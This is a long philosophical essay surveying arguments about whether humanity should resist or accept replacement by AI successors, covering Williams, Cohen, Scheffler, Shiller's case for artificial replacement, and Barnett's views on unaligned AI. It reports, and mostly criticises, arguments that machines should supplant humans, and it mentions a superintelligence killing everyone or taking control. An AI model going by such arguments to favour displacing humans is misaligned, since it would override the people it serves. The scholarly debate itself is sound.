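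Finally, he supposes that the aliens have studied human history and concluded that human prejudices can't be reformed, and that things in this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Williams claims that believers in universal principles who were reluctant to agree couldn't be sure that their reluctance wasn't just another selfish prejudice. At that point, he says, the only question left is "Which side are you on?" He doesn't claim that wise aliens would judge humans this way, or that every believer in universal principles would have to agree with them.

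Grau quotes Singer's reply: "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could see no alternative to removing humanity. But if that were the only way to avoid much greater misery and injustice, he thinks people should reject their tribal instincts and accept it. This answer is direct, but its weakness in practice is that people would have to know that the judge was fair, even though the judge would gain the planet by removing them.

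Williams's challenge works better against utilitarians than against others who believe in universal principles. Someone might think that no rational being may kill an innocent one to make the world better. That principle mentions no species, and it forbids the aliens to remove humans as well as humans to remove peaceful aliens. A person who holds it can join the resistance without being prejudiced in favour of humans. Williams partly allows for this. He says that universal principles needn't favour the collaborators, and that the two species might do best to sign a non-aggression pact and keep their distance.

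The principle helps less if the aliens kill nobody and instead persuade people, by honest argument, to have no more children. Anyone who still wanted to resist would need a reason to care about humanity's future that doesn't depend on anyone's rights, and loyalty to the species is one candidate.

The aliens also differ from AI because they have lives and interests of their own before humans have to decide anything, whereas machines able to replace humans will exist only if people make them. It would be strange to build such machines before asking whether to resist them.

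### Whether a racist could argue in the same way

Musk's reply to Page would have sounded very different if he had said he was pro-white instead of pro-human. A racist could also say that white people matter more to him, without claiming that they matter more objectively. It isn't obvious why favoring someone because she's white needs further justification if favoring someone because she's human doesn't.

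Williams anticipated this. He observes that few racists have justified discrimination by race alone. Some gave no justification, and others, when pressed, claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. Those claims were the right kind of thing to be a reason, but they were false, and people believed them because they supported an unjust system. The preference for humans doesn't depend on false claims like these; people who run into a burning building to save someone, for example, aren't acting on a theory about human intelligence.

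Savulescu replies that this difference is accidental. A racist could stop at race and offer no theory, and a defender of humans could offer a bad theory, such as that only humans have souls. Grau objects that this misses the point, because Williams was describing how the prejudices have actually worked, not how they might have. Grau is right about what Williams meant, but Savulescu's point still weakens Williams's argument. A racist who offered no theory would be no better than one who did, so offering no theory can't be what makes the preference for humans acceptable. Williams himself admits that the difference doesn't prove the preference isn't a prejudice.

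Williams's second answer is that oppressed people can speak for themselves, demand a justification, and show that the one they get is a lie. Animals can't, so the only question humans face about them is how to treat them. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" has already wronged them. This seems a real difference between racism and the preference for humans over pigs. But it disappears when the other party can argue, so it can't be used against AI successors that can. Williams himself says that a human who saw the aliens' arrival as merely a question of how to treat them would have badly underestimated the problem.

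A better answer starts from an observation that Williams mentions but doesn't develop. Many people dislike group loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. One plausible explanation is that dominant groups use loyalty to keep others down, whereas weaker groups may need it to survive. When a small nation defends its language against an empire, people don't usually compare it to a slave owner. Humans dominate pigs but would be weaker than machines that could replace them. If that explanation is right, loyalty to humanity is easier to justify when the other side is a superintelligence than when it is a pig. It would become objectionable again if humans were the stronger group and the machines were conscious and helpless.

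Savulescu also objects that the boundary of a species is arbitrary, because it depends on chromosomes and on who can interbreed with whom. He asks people to imagine discovering that half their neighbours are made of silicon instead of carbon. Most people probably wouldn't mind much, and he concludes that species doesn't really matter to them. Grau replies that people who care about humanity have in mind an everyday idea of one another that is much older than genetics and would include the silicon neighbours. But if that idea includes them, it may also include some of the machines, and then loyalty to humanity will no longer settle whom to side with.

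Savulescu himself helps to build a more modest defence of partiality in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016). It starts with the burning building. If the human beings inside are permanently unconscious, people feel much less pressure to send every fire engine. If a permanently unconscious human is in one room and a kind, intelligent alien is in another, and there is time to save only one, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu think the rescuer should save the alien. In these cases, being a person matters more than being human.

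Then they change the case so that the human is a person too. Now it seems at least plausible that the rescuer may choose the human. Likewise, a man may save his drowning brother instead of two strangers, although he may not save one person instead of two because that person shares his race. To explain why shared humanity is more like brotherhood than like shared race, they suggest that humans have a long common history in which they developed language, reason and everything else that makes them persons. It isn't clear that this works, since nationalists also appeal to shared history, and the three admit that their account may itself be speciesism.

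This defence of partiality lets humans favour one another only after meeting their duties to every person, human or not. That limit does more to separate it from racism than the history does, because the racists who defended slavery observed no such limit. But it also makes the preference for humans little more than a tie-breaker. A rescuer may choose a human over an equally endangered machine person, but a government may not enslave a million machine persons to make humans a little more comfortable.

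### Cohen on keeping what already exists

People can also prefer humans to their replacements without invoking loyalty to their species, because humans already exist and are worth keeping. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a general bias of this kind in his essay "Rescuing Conservatism". According to Pugh and colleagues, he thought people have reason to keep valuable things even when they could replace them with something more valuable.

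He distinguished two kinds of valuing. In particular valuing, people value a good thing itself, not only the amount of goodness in it. Pugh and colleagues illustrate this with the Great Pyramid of Giza. Suppose engineers could build a more beautiful pyramid, but only by demolishing the old one to use its site. Many people would refuse, even while recognising that the new pyramid would be more beautiful. In personal valuing, people value something because of its connection with them. A family may keep a battered dining table because a grandfather made it, even though they could buy a better one.

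Cohen thought that human beings have a certain kind of value and that they are also "us". He wouldn't even want to remove all the bad features of human nature, such as envy, because they are part of the whole that people cherish.

Pugh and colleagues think Cohen's view does little to rule out human enhancement, since longer lives or better memories would preserve much of what people value in being human. The view is a stronger objection to replacement by AI. Enhancement is like sanding and revarnishing an old table, which the family still keeps, while replacement is like burning the table and buying a new one. If machines are better than humans only in the way that the new pyramid is better than the old one, Cohen's view gives people a good reason to refuse to be replaced.

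Sceptics suspect that this is merely a bias toward the status quo. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for that bias: someone who objects both to making people cleverer and to making them less clever should explain why the present level is exactly right. The test is awkward for anyone who claims that present-day humans are the best possible beings, but Cohen does not claim this. He can admit that a better species is possible and still want to keep this one, just as a man can love his wife without believing that she is the best woman in the world.

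Cohen's view has other limits. He accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh the reason to keep what exists, though people should then mourn what they lost. Someone who thinks machines would be vastly better than humans can therefore accept his view and still favor replacement. This reason also applies to anything valuable that already exists, so if conscious machines existed, people would have a similar reason not to scrap them for better machines or for more humans. It also doesn't count against adding machines to a world that keeps its humans.

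### Scheffler on needing people to come after us

Cohen focuses on the value of what exists now. Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people value now depends on other people living later. By "afterlife" he means the survival of other human beings after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die.

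The asteroid in Scheffler's first story doesn't shorten the reader's own life, yet most people would be appalled. Part of their reaction is grief for the friends and children who would die in the collision. To set that grief aside, Scheffler borrows a second story from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people can no longer have babies. Everyone already alive lives as long as they would have anyway, and then humanity ends.

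Scheffler thinks that people would still lose heart. A cancer researcher might see no point in a project that would take decades to help anyone. Scheffler suspects that people would also lose motivation for activities that don't obviously depend on the future, including writing novels and studying history. People know that they and everyone they love will die, and mostly carry on with their lives. Scheffler concludes that if learning that there would be no future strangers would upset their lives more, then in one respect the existence of those strangers matters more to them than their own survival.

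This is a conjecture about psychology that nobody can test by experiment. Commenting on Scheffler's lectures, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that many things, such as music and friendship, would keep their value. People's reactions would probably vary. A hospice nurse already does work whose benefits end within weeks, and she may find it the most worthwhile thing in her life.

If Scheffler is even partly right, people have a strong reason to care about human extinction without successors, and that reason doesn't depend on humans being better than other species. The implications of his argument for extinction with successors are less clear. A mathematician might be content for a machine to finish her proof, but a cancer researcher's work would be no use to machines, which don't get cancer. Someone who composes hymns or writes down her grandmother's recipes may want humans to use them,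 or she may only want someone to enjoy them, human or not. Scheffler's stories remove every successor at once, so they can't show which kind people need.

### Permission to resist and a duty to resist

All this supports the claim that people are permitted to resist replacement. The surrender argument depends on the stronger claim that they are obliged to resist, because nobody is to blame for failing to do something optional. Giving a kidney to a stranger is admirable, for example, but people who keep both kidneys have done nothing shameful.

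Suppose one country invades another, and a young baker in the invaded country, who is neither a coward nor a spy, declines to fight. He doesn't feel the country is worth dying for, and he suspects the invaders would run it rather well.

Williams's appeal to loyalty gives the baker's friends a reason to fight, but it is doubtful that it gives the baker one. Grau explains that Williams, in other work, held that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach it by sound deliberation from what already motivates him. The baker may be more attached to his country than he realises, and a long talk with his grandmother might bring this out. But if honest reflection would not move him, then on Williams's own theory loyalty gives him no reason to enlist. The same goes for Richard Sutton or anyone else who, after careful thought, feels no special attachment to the human species. If Williams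 asks them which side they are on, he can't show that their answer is wrong.

Partiality is sometimes a duty. A father who let his daughter drown so that he could save a stranger's child would do something terrible. But his daughter depends on him, and he has looked after her for years. The baker's tie to his fellow citizens is much weaker, and his tie to humanity is weaker still. Pugh and colleagues use their version only to show that a rescuer may choose the human. They also report the philosopher Jeff McMahan's view that membership of a species could justify doing only "marginally more" for fellow members.

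Cohen's argument comes closer to establishing a duty. If the Great Pyramid has value in itself, everyone has a reason not to blow it up, including people who find it dull, but it doesn't follow that everyone must guard it. Scheffler's argument gives each person a reason to want humanity to continue, because their own projects may depend on it. But neglecting one's own projects is usually foolish rather than disloyal, and a baker may have no projects beyond next week's baking.

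Savulescu grants that morality can require people to die for their country, but adds that someone with that duty might still have most reason to desert, because self-interest also gives people reasons to act. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams had asked what morality allows. If Savulescu is right, though, the surrender argument has a further problem, because a person could fail in a duty to resist without being unreasonable, and people don't usually think that frightened deserters deserve to die.

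The baker does have some duties. Other people are defending him, and it would be unfair to take their protection and give nothing in return. Many countries with conscription have let conscientious objectors work in hospitals or on farms instead, which suggests that the duty is to do one's share, not necessarily to fight. He also mustn't show the invaders an unguarded bridge, which would be worse than staying at home because he would be helping to harm people who hadn't agreed to it. An engineer who knowingly builds a machine that will take control from everyone is much more like a baker who shows the invaders the bridge than one who stays at home.

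For most people, resisting replacement would also require far less sacrifice than fighting a war. It might mean voting for a candidate who supports inspections, or refusing a particular job. A duty is easier to establish when it is easy to fulfil. Someone who sees a house on fire ought to call the fire brigade, even if he has no duty to run inside. So if machines threatened to kill people or rule them against their will, those who could easily help prevent it probably ought to.

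But this duty is owed to the people in danger and doesn't come from loyalty to the species. A visiting Martian who could prevent a massacre of humans with a telephone call would have the same duty. It doesn't arise when nobody is in danger and nobody objects. If the human population dwindled over several centuries because people freely chose to have fewer children, and machines looked after the last of them kindly, someone who watched this without regret might be missing something that Cohen and Scheffler rightly care about, but she wouldn't have deserted anyone.

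## The argument that better-off successors should take our place

Some philosophers would help bring about such a decline, rather than just watch it without regret. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humans should arrange their own extinction once they can make artificial beings whose lives are much better than human ones. Dietrich wanted machines to take over largely because humans behave so badly, but Shiller's argument would apply even to a species that behaved perfectly, as long as its replacements could have much better lives.

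### From better lives to making way

The argument has four premises:

1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble human minds in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to give those minds much better lives than humans have.
3. Land, energy and materials are limited, and would produce more well-being if they went to artificial beings instead of humans.
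4. When people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.

Shiller concludes that humans should let better-off successors take our place. He mostly takes premise 1 for granted but argues for it briefly. If artificial parts can do what neurons do, he says, a machine with those parts arranged in the right way would act as people do, and it would be hard to deny that the machine had feelings.

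Shiller supports premise 2 by pointing out that evolution shaped human bodies for survival, not happiness. People get arthritis, want things they can't have, and are cruel to one another. He argues that a designer could leave all this out. This is more plausible for arthritis than for cruelty, because developers now train language models on human writing, which contains plenty of spite and vanity, and they can't simply delete a trait they dislike. Shiller wrote before this method became dominant.

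Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, make a more detailed case for something like premise 3. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". A digital mind might run thousands of times faster than a brain and so have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. It wouldn't need heating or dental care, and its designers might remove the boredom that stops people from enjoying the same song forever. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, Shulman and Bostrom think this would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce.

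They also mention that digital minds would be easy to copy. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that this confuses a being that gets more out of resources than a human does with a group that outweighs humans by its numbers. Fifty tourists, for example, have no better claim to a farmhouse than the family of four who live there. Premise 3 is therefore more persuasive if it relies on each successor having a better life rather than on there being more successors.

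Shiller derives premise 4 from a more familiar principle, that people shouldn't benefit themselves by doing far greater harm to future generations. Most people accept this about climate change. But a serious climate policy changes which jobs people take, whom they meet and, before long, who is born. People who grow up in the hotter world would never have existed in the cooler one, and if their lives are worth living, they can hardly say that the pollution made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. If polluting is still wrong, Shiller reasons, it must be wrong because it leads to less well-being, regardless of who has it. That also seems to give people a reason to choose more well-being when they can.

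That last step is doubtful, because people might owe later generations decent lives without owing them the best lives possible, just as a host owes his guests a decent meal but not the best one money can buy. Shiller answers that nearly every large policy does the future some good and some harm, so nobody could justify such a policy without giving some weight to the good. He is right, but that weight may be far less than would justify ending the species.

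Premise 4 also applies only when the sacrifice is comparatively small. If Scheffler is right that many human projects depend on there being future humans, people might lose a great deal by knowing that their species was ending. Shiller replies that the last humans needn't despair, because they would have one another and their artificial offspring for company.

### What Shiller asks of people alive today

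Under Shiller's proposal, humans would die out by having artificial children instead of biological ones, or by having fewer children in each generation. He says the proposal doesn't involve suicide or justify forcing replacement on people who don't want it. If each generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would shrink to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

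He also doesn't want to stop anyone from having children. He says it would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to replace itself, but leaves open whether people are obliged to do so.

These concessions make it unlikely that humans would die out. If most people stopped having children and a few didn't, the next generation would consist entirely of the children of those few, and many of them would probably want families too. Without force, humans would go extinct only if nearly everyone agreed to stop having children, generation after generation. Shiller says that keeping a token number of humans in small communities, for the sake of diversity, would be consistent with the spirit of his proposal.

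He considers three objections to replacement. One is that human imperfections make life deeper and more worthwhile. He replies that designers could give the beings they make whatever imperfections are good for them, and that humans are very unlikely to have exactly the right ones. People also don't instill flaws in children for this reason, for example by teaching them to waste money so that being solvent will mean more to them later.

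Another objection is that medicine could improve humans instead. Shiller expects starting from scratch to be easier than repairing a body that nobody designed for repair, and adds that even a perfected human would still need food and space. The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than humans do.

Shiller admits that he may have overlooked some other reason humans are hard to replace. Cohen's reason for keeping valuable things that already exist seems to be one. It doesn't depend on humans being natural, imperfect or diverse, so Shiller's replies don't address it.

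Shiller also says that readers may treat the argument as a reductio, concluding that one of its premises must be false because they lead to something unacceptable. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, find the same choice between accepting a conclusion and rejecting a premise throughout recent work on animal and machine minds. For example, many philosophers think that a being deserves at least equal rights if it can deliberate consciously as well as humans can, and it isn't unreasonable to predict that AI systems will soon be able to. Together, these claims could make human interests a low priority, especially if there were a great many such systems. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong don't say whether people should accept that conclusion or give up one of the claims.

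### How sure one would have to be

Suppose that a human life is worth 10 units of well-being, that a successor's life is worth 15 if the successor is conscious and 0 if it isn't, and that there would be as many successors as humans. If the probability that the successors are conscious is *p*, the expected value of a successor's life is 15*p*. For replacement not to lower expected well-being, 15*p* must be at least 10, so *p* must be at least two-thirds.

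Now suppose that replacement also causes a loss of 1 unit per life, perhaps because the successors need expensive upkeep. It then breaks even when 15*p* − 1 = 10, or *p* = 11/15, about 73 percent. If only the generation that makes the change bears the loss, the average over a hundred equally large generations is 0.01 units per life, and the threshold falls back to about 67 percent. The risk that the successors aren't conscious doesn't shrink in this way, because it affects every generation of them equally.

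Other changes to the example matter more. If one conscious successor in ten were miserable, with a life worth −15, the average conscious life would be worth 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 15 = 12, and the threshold would rise to 10/12, or about 83 percent. But if the resources that support one human could support ten successors, each worth 15 if conscious, the threshold would fall to 10/150, or less than 7 percent. Anyone who simply adds up well-being would then have to replace humanity with machines that were probably unconscious. Some people will take this as a reason not to simply add up well-being.

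The calculation also assumes that people must decide now. If *p* is 80 percent, immediate replacement is worth 12 units per life, compared with 10 for a human life. But if people could first find out whether the machines were conscious, they would replace humans only if the answer was yes, for an average of 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 10 = 14. Waiting one generation to find out would lose 2 units per life in that generation and gain 2 in every generation afterwards. So if people have a good chance of learning more and the future is long, even someone who accepts Shiller's argument should wait.

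People may never know whether they have created an artificial mind, a view that Shiller himself calls "very reasonable". He has since tried to measure the evidence. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 perspectives on what consciousness requires. Some emphasise how a system processes information, and others its similarity to living things. Experts estimated how likely various systems were to have properties such as an internal model of themselves, and the researchers calculated how far 206 such indicators raised or lowered the probability of consciousness on each perspective. They then averaged the results, giving more weight to the perspectives that other experts found more plausible.

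On balance, the evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and some perspectives supported it. The evidence counted much more strongly against consciousness in ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, and strongly in favour of it in chickens. But the study is more informative about chatbots that are now two years old than about the beings Shiller has in mind, which don't exist yet.

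Nobody should put the model's output straight into the break-even calculation either. *Summarizing the evidence on AI and chicken consciousness* warns that the results depend heavily on the prior, the probability assigned before seeing the evidence. Suppose some evidence is four times as likely if a machine is conscious as if it isn't. Someone who began at 50 percent should move to 80 percent, above the two-thirds threshold, while someone who began at 10 percent should move only to about 31 percent. Both would have reasoned correctly, but they would disagree about whether to replace humanity.

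Caution doesn't settle whether machines should replace us, because people can be cautious about different mistakes. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whose work Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review, thinks that treating an unconscious being as conscious often does less harm than the opposite mistake. That seems right when the precaution is to stop mistreating a chatbot. But if the precaution is to let machines replace us, and they turn out not to be conscious, nobody would be left to benefit or to correct the mistake.

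### If nobody is worse off for not existing

The break-even calculation counts a successor's happiness as a gain, even though a successor who was never created would not miss it. People who hold a person-affecting view reject this because they think an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, no child has lost anything.

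On this view, the 15 units that each successor would enjoy give nobody a reason to create it, because if humans continue instead, no successor exists to be worse off. If creating successors leaves each person now alive 1 unit worse off, that loss makes replacement worse than carrying on. There is no break-even probability, because replacement is worse even if the successors are certain to be conscious. It would still be worse if their lives were worth 1,500 units each.

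But a person-affecting view gives just as little support to people who want humanity to continue forever. The future humans whose lives would be worth 10 units also lose nothing if nobody conceives them. If replacement left existing people no worse off, the view would give no reason to prefer either future, and if the machines made existing people's lives more comfortable, it would favour replacement. A childless man of ninety might be better off with a kind robot nurse, even if her successors took over the world after his death. On this view, the strongest objection to replacement would be that it upset some people who were still alive.

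Person-affecting views also have trouble with climate change, for the reason Shiller gives. If pollution changes who will exist, it seems to wrong almost nobody in the distant future. Many philosophers find this unacceptable and adopt a weaker view, such as that nobody has to create happy beings, but anyone who is going to create someone should choose whoever would have the best life. This view partly restores Shiller's argument, because it favours an artificial child over a biological one for a couple who want a child of some kind, though it gives people who would otherwise have no children no reason to have artificial ones.

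A total view, which adds up everyone's well-being whether or not they would exist anyway, therefore supports Shiller's argument most strongly, and a strict person-affecting view supports it least. Philosophers have disagreed about these views for decades, and the question of which is right is at least as uncertain as the question of machine consciousness.

### Extinction by a machine with alien values

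Shiller imagines well-designed successors and willing humans, but a superintelligence with aims that humans don't share might kill everyone. Nearly everybody thinks this would be bad, though they disagree about why. Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as philosophers separate dying from being dead, and sorts opinions into three groups.

People with an equivalence view think extinction is bad only because of how it happens. Those with a further-loss view think the absence of humans afterwards is also bad. Pro-extinctionists think the absence would be an improvement, though most oppose killing anyone to bring it about. The table shows how each group would judge two ways a superintelligence with alien values might end the species.

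| | It kills everyone | It honestly persuades everyone to have no children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad, if nobody suffers |
| Further-loss | Very bad, because of the deaths and everything lost afterwards | Still very bad, because of everything lost afterwards |
| Pro-extinctionist | A terrible process with a better state at the end | Good, or at least better than humans continuing |

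Equivalence theorists might disagree about how bad it would be if the machine killed everyone instantly and painlessly. Those who think death harms the person who dies would still call it very bad, but followers of Epicurus, who thought death doesn't harm the dead, might not. Torres, who mostly holds an equivalence view, adds that a catastrophe could cause unusual despair if people knew humanity wouldn't survive it, because they couldn't console themselves that life would go on.

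Further-loss theorists disagree about what would be lost. Many count the happiness of the people who could live in the future. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years with a stable population and lives of a hundred years. Others count unfinished science, music that nobody will play again, or the loss of the only beings known to act for moral reasons.

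How they judge a superintelligence therefore depends on what it does next. If it is conscious and happy, or makes other beings that are, it might replace much of the lost happiness, though not the murdered people. For someone who cares mainly about music, it would have to write music to replace what was lost.

Shiller fits this classification awkwardly. Like a pro-extinctionist, he thinks a world without humans could be better than one with them, but only because something better would take their place. If the successors turned out to be unconscious, he would have the same reason as a further-loss theorist to regret the replacement.

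Matthew Barnett, a writer who co-founded an AI company, argues in his *Quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum that AIs that don't share human preferences may have moral value comparable to that of humans, though many people assume they would have none. He thinks that if consciousness is a physical process, sufficiently sophisticated AIs will probably be conscious, whatever their preferences. His *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) adds that octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious although their last common ancestor was a very primitive flatworm, which suggests that consciousness isn't a rare accident. Even a machine that wanted only paperclips might get real satisfaction from making them, as some people do from owning an expensive watch.

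Barnett also doubts that AIs will want anything as strange as paperclips. Developers will probably train them on human writing, so they will pick up many human concepts, including moral ones. He may be right, but a machine could learn human concepts without sharing human preferences, just as a con man can understand trust without caring about it. Barnett accepts this, and thinks only that extreme indifference is less likely than people suppose. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, thinks an AI civilisation could as easily resemble an automated PepsiCo, spreading through the universe and pursuing its equivalent of profit.

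Training on human writing makes an AI more likely to share human concepts, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the AI is conscious. A parrot that says "I'm lonely" has probably heard someone say it, and a language model has read millions of people describing their loneliness. The model's descriptions of its feelings are therefore weaker evidence that it has any.

In *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, Barnett compares replacement by AI with the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next. He says an asteroid that killed everyone might leave an empty planet, whereas machines would probably continue civilisation. In his view, anyone who regards the two outcomes as equally catastrophic must care about the human species for its own sake, which he considers speciesist. One reader replied that Barnett had given no evidence that an AI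 civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. Barnett answered that it could just as easily be more valuable, so people should suspend judgement.

The two cases aren't quite symmetrical, though, because people know that humans are conscious and that many human lives are worth living, but don't know either of these things about future AIs. That uncertainty seems a good reason to investigate before replacing anyone. Barnett is willing to compare human extinction with other outcomes, but he isn't recommending it, since he says it would be a disaster if everyone now alive died.

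### Duties to people who already exist

If it is wrong to kill an innocent person to make the world better, it is also wrong to kill people to make room for happier beings. Shiller avoids this objection by ruling out force, but other ways of replacing people might involve it. A company that released an uncontrollable machine couldn't defend itself by citing the happiness of Shiller's successors, because his argument doesn't permit endangering anyone.

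Duties to existing people can also count in favour of building advanced AI. Barnett expects it to speed up medicine and perhaps cure ageing, so delaying it would let many people die who might have lived. He thinks going faster is sensible for someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15 percent. Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years, and AI has a 15 percent chance of killing her immediately. To break even, she would need to live about 47 more years (40/0.85) if it doesn't kill her, and a cure for ageing would give her much more than that.

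But she might do better still by waiting five years for a safer machine. She would also be risking the lives of neighbours who might prefer the 40 years they expect. And she wants the machine as a doctor, so her reasoning doesn't imply that she has a duty to make way for it.

### Sharing the world, or not creating rivals

Humans could share the world with something better, though Shiller presents a choice between filling it with one or the other. Balistreri's *Why Should We Build Artificial People?* accepts that humans and intelligent machines could live together peacefully, and that the machines could become a very important resource for humans. He still thinks that making machines with full moral standing may be less desirable than it first appears. One difficulty is that such machines may not want to be used as a resource.

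*Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes a compromise in which digital minds get the vast majority of resources and humans keep some. This could leave humans better off than they are now, because a huge population of digital minds would produce far more. If the economy grew a thousandfold and humans received 1 percent of it, they would have ten times as much as they do today.

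Someone who only wants to maximise well-being could object that the humans' 1 percent would produce more of it if the machines had that share too. On the figures used earlier, with an 80 percent chance that the successors are conscious, replacing everyone gives an expected 12 units of well-being per life. Keeping a tenth of the population human gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8. The mixed world is slightly worse on average, but it guarantees that somebody is conscious. That seems a very good trade-off, and it also spares people from choosing between two kinds of being when they understand only one.

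The bargain might not last, because humans with a small share of the world's energy would depend on the goodwill of machines that didn't need them. Coexistence means humans don't have to choose replacement, but they would still risk losing control.

Sherri Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, would rather not create such rivals. She worries that if people make beings whose interests outweigh human ones, they will have to put those beings first, and may even have to make more of them. A utilitarian who wants as much pleasure in the world as possible would find it hard to justify making only one.

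Conklin's argument against this borrows from anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. She uses a mild version, which says people should have fewer children for a while because a smaller population would protect the climate and so help humanity survive. Machines with superhuman interests would need electricity and hard-to-extract metals. They would wear out quickly, and floods and fires could destroy the power grids that keep them running. Making ever more of them would therefore endanger the machines as well as humans. She concludes that the duty not to create them is stronger than any duty to create them.

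Conklin's conclusion depends on technology staying wasteful. Shulman and Bostrom expect a digital mind eventually to need far fewer resources than a human body, and metals, unlike oil, remain after use. Conklin answers that people have struggled to recycle even glass. That is a fair point about the next few decades, but superhumanly capable machines might be better at recycling. Her argument also applies better to a world in which machines are added to eight billion humans than to Shiller's, in which the humans gradually use less and less. It is a stronger argument for making few such beings, and making them slowly, than for never making any.

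People still have a reason to decide before such machines exist. They don't wrong a machine by not building it, but once it exists, it may have moral claims that they would be wrong to ignore.

### Where Shiller contradicts the surrender argument

Suppose everyone knows for certain that the machines are conscious, kind and much happier than humans. Over several centuries, people freely choose to have artificial children until the last human dies in comfort, although they could have gone on living well as humans. According to the surrender argument, they deserve blame because they gave up their survival unnecessarily, but Shiller thinks they did something good and decent.

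Shiller and Williams disagree about whether humans have a strong reason to keep their species going, apart from the good it does for anyone. Shiller thinks they don't, and regards attachment to the species as a bias like attachment to one's own race, whereas Williams thought that loyalty to human beings needed no further justification. There is less disagreement over the narrower version of the surrender argument, which objects only to depending irrevocably on a party that doesn't need humans. The last humans would depend on their successors to look after them, but Shiller assumes that the successors will have been made to be caring. Whether anyone could be sure of that is more an engineering question than a philosophical one.

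In most other cases, the two sides are discussing different questions. Shiller is asking who should exist, while the surrender argument's supporters are mainly worried about who is in control. His argument doesn't support a machine that seizes power or kills people, and the humans in his scenario might govern themselves until the end. The surrender argument's supporters can accept that a happy artificial being would be good to have in the world.

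Shiller also ranks outcomes, whereas a charge of surrender is about how people behaved. Someone can agree with him that a world of happy machines would be better than a human one and still blame an executive who tried to bring it about without asking anybody. Shiller doesn't claim that humans deserve to die out; in his view, they would be making way for the sake of their successors.

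## AI as humanity's descendants, and the appeal to evolution

Shiller asks people to make way for beings who would be better off than they are. Other writers say that the machines would be humanity's descendants, so leaving them the world would be no more shameful than leaving a house to a daughter. Others say that evolution, or the universe, is heading towards machine intelligence, and that people should help it along or at least keep out of its way. Writers often use both arguments, but neither depends on the other, since machines could be humanity's descendants in a universe with no direction, and something unrelated to humanity could be an important step in the universe's development.

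### Mind children

The family argument's slogan comes from Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). In a passage quoted by The New Atlantis, he looked forward to a world in which cultural change has swept the human race away, "usurped by its own artificial progeny". The word "usurped" fits the family argument poorly, since an heir can simply wait to inherit. According to Truthdig, Moravec also said that after four billion years of competing with one another, human genes "have finally outsmarted themselves".

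Marvin Minsky put it more gently in a 1994 article for Scientific American, where he said that robots would inherit the Earth but would be our children. He argued that people owe their minds to all the creatures that ever took part in evolution, and should make sure that this work doesn't go to waste. But those creatures, such as trilobites looking for food, weren't working on a shared project, so nobody lets them down by failing to build robots.

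Moravec thought that people could also become machines themselves. He believed that a person is a pattern, so copying the pattern into a robot would preserve the person. This is different from having mind children, because someone who copies himself into a robot hasn't had a child, but people easily confuse the two. For example, *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host told his guests, all of whom worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead.

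The political scientist Charles Rubin attacked both ideas in The New Atlantis in 2003. He asked whom Moravec meant by "we", because a robot that thought thousands of times faster than a person, never forgot anything and had different senses would have little in common with the person it came from. Moravec partly conceded this. He expected uploaded people's memories to lose their relevance and end up in "a dusty archive", and he called personal immortality a way to coddle people's sentimentality for a while.

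Rubin also objected that a mind child needn't resemble its parents for long. Human brains still contain very old structures because evolution builds on whatever is already there, whereas machines that redesign themselves can discard any part of their design. He saw no reason to expect them to keep love or compassion, so he thought they might treat humans as "prey" instead of parents.

He was right that an inheritance is a weak guarantee if the heir can delete it. But he also argued that humans can't understand what such beings would want. If so, he had no more reason to expect them to be predators than Moravec had to expect them to be dutiful children.

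### Hanson's general theory of descendants

Moravec and Minsky may have been speaking figuratively, but Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, writes in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that future AIs will be "literally our descendants". His argument has three steps.

He starts with the claim that evolved creatures are reliably wary of rivals living at the same time, even similar ones, and reliably indulge their descendants, even very different ones. For example, an old lion fights other males his own age, while a human father pays for his daughter's music lessons even if he can't understand her music.

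*Who Are Your "Descendants"?* defines the word broadly. Hanson argues that Darwinian selection can work on anything that tends to cause similar things with a similar tendency, and that the later things are descendants of the earlier ones, whether or not DNA is involved. He thinks that for at least the last ten thousand years, people have inherited most of what shapes their behaviour through culture. So someone who persuades a neighbour to take up beekeeping has a descendant of a sort, although the two share no recent ancestors.

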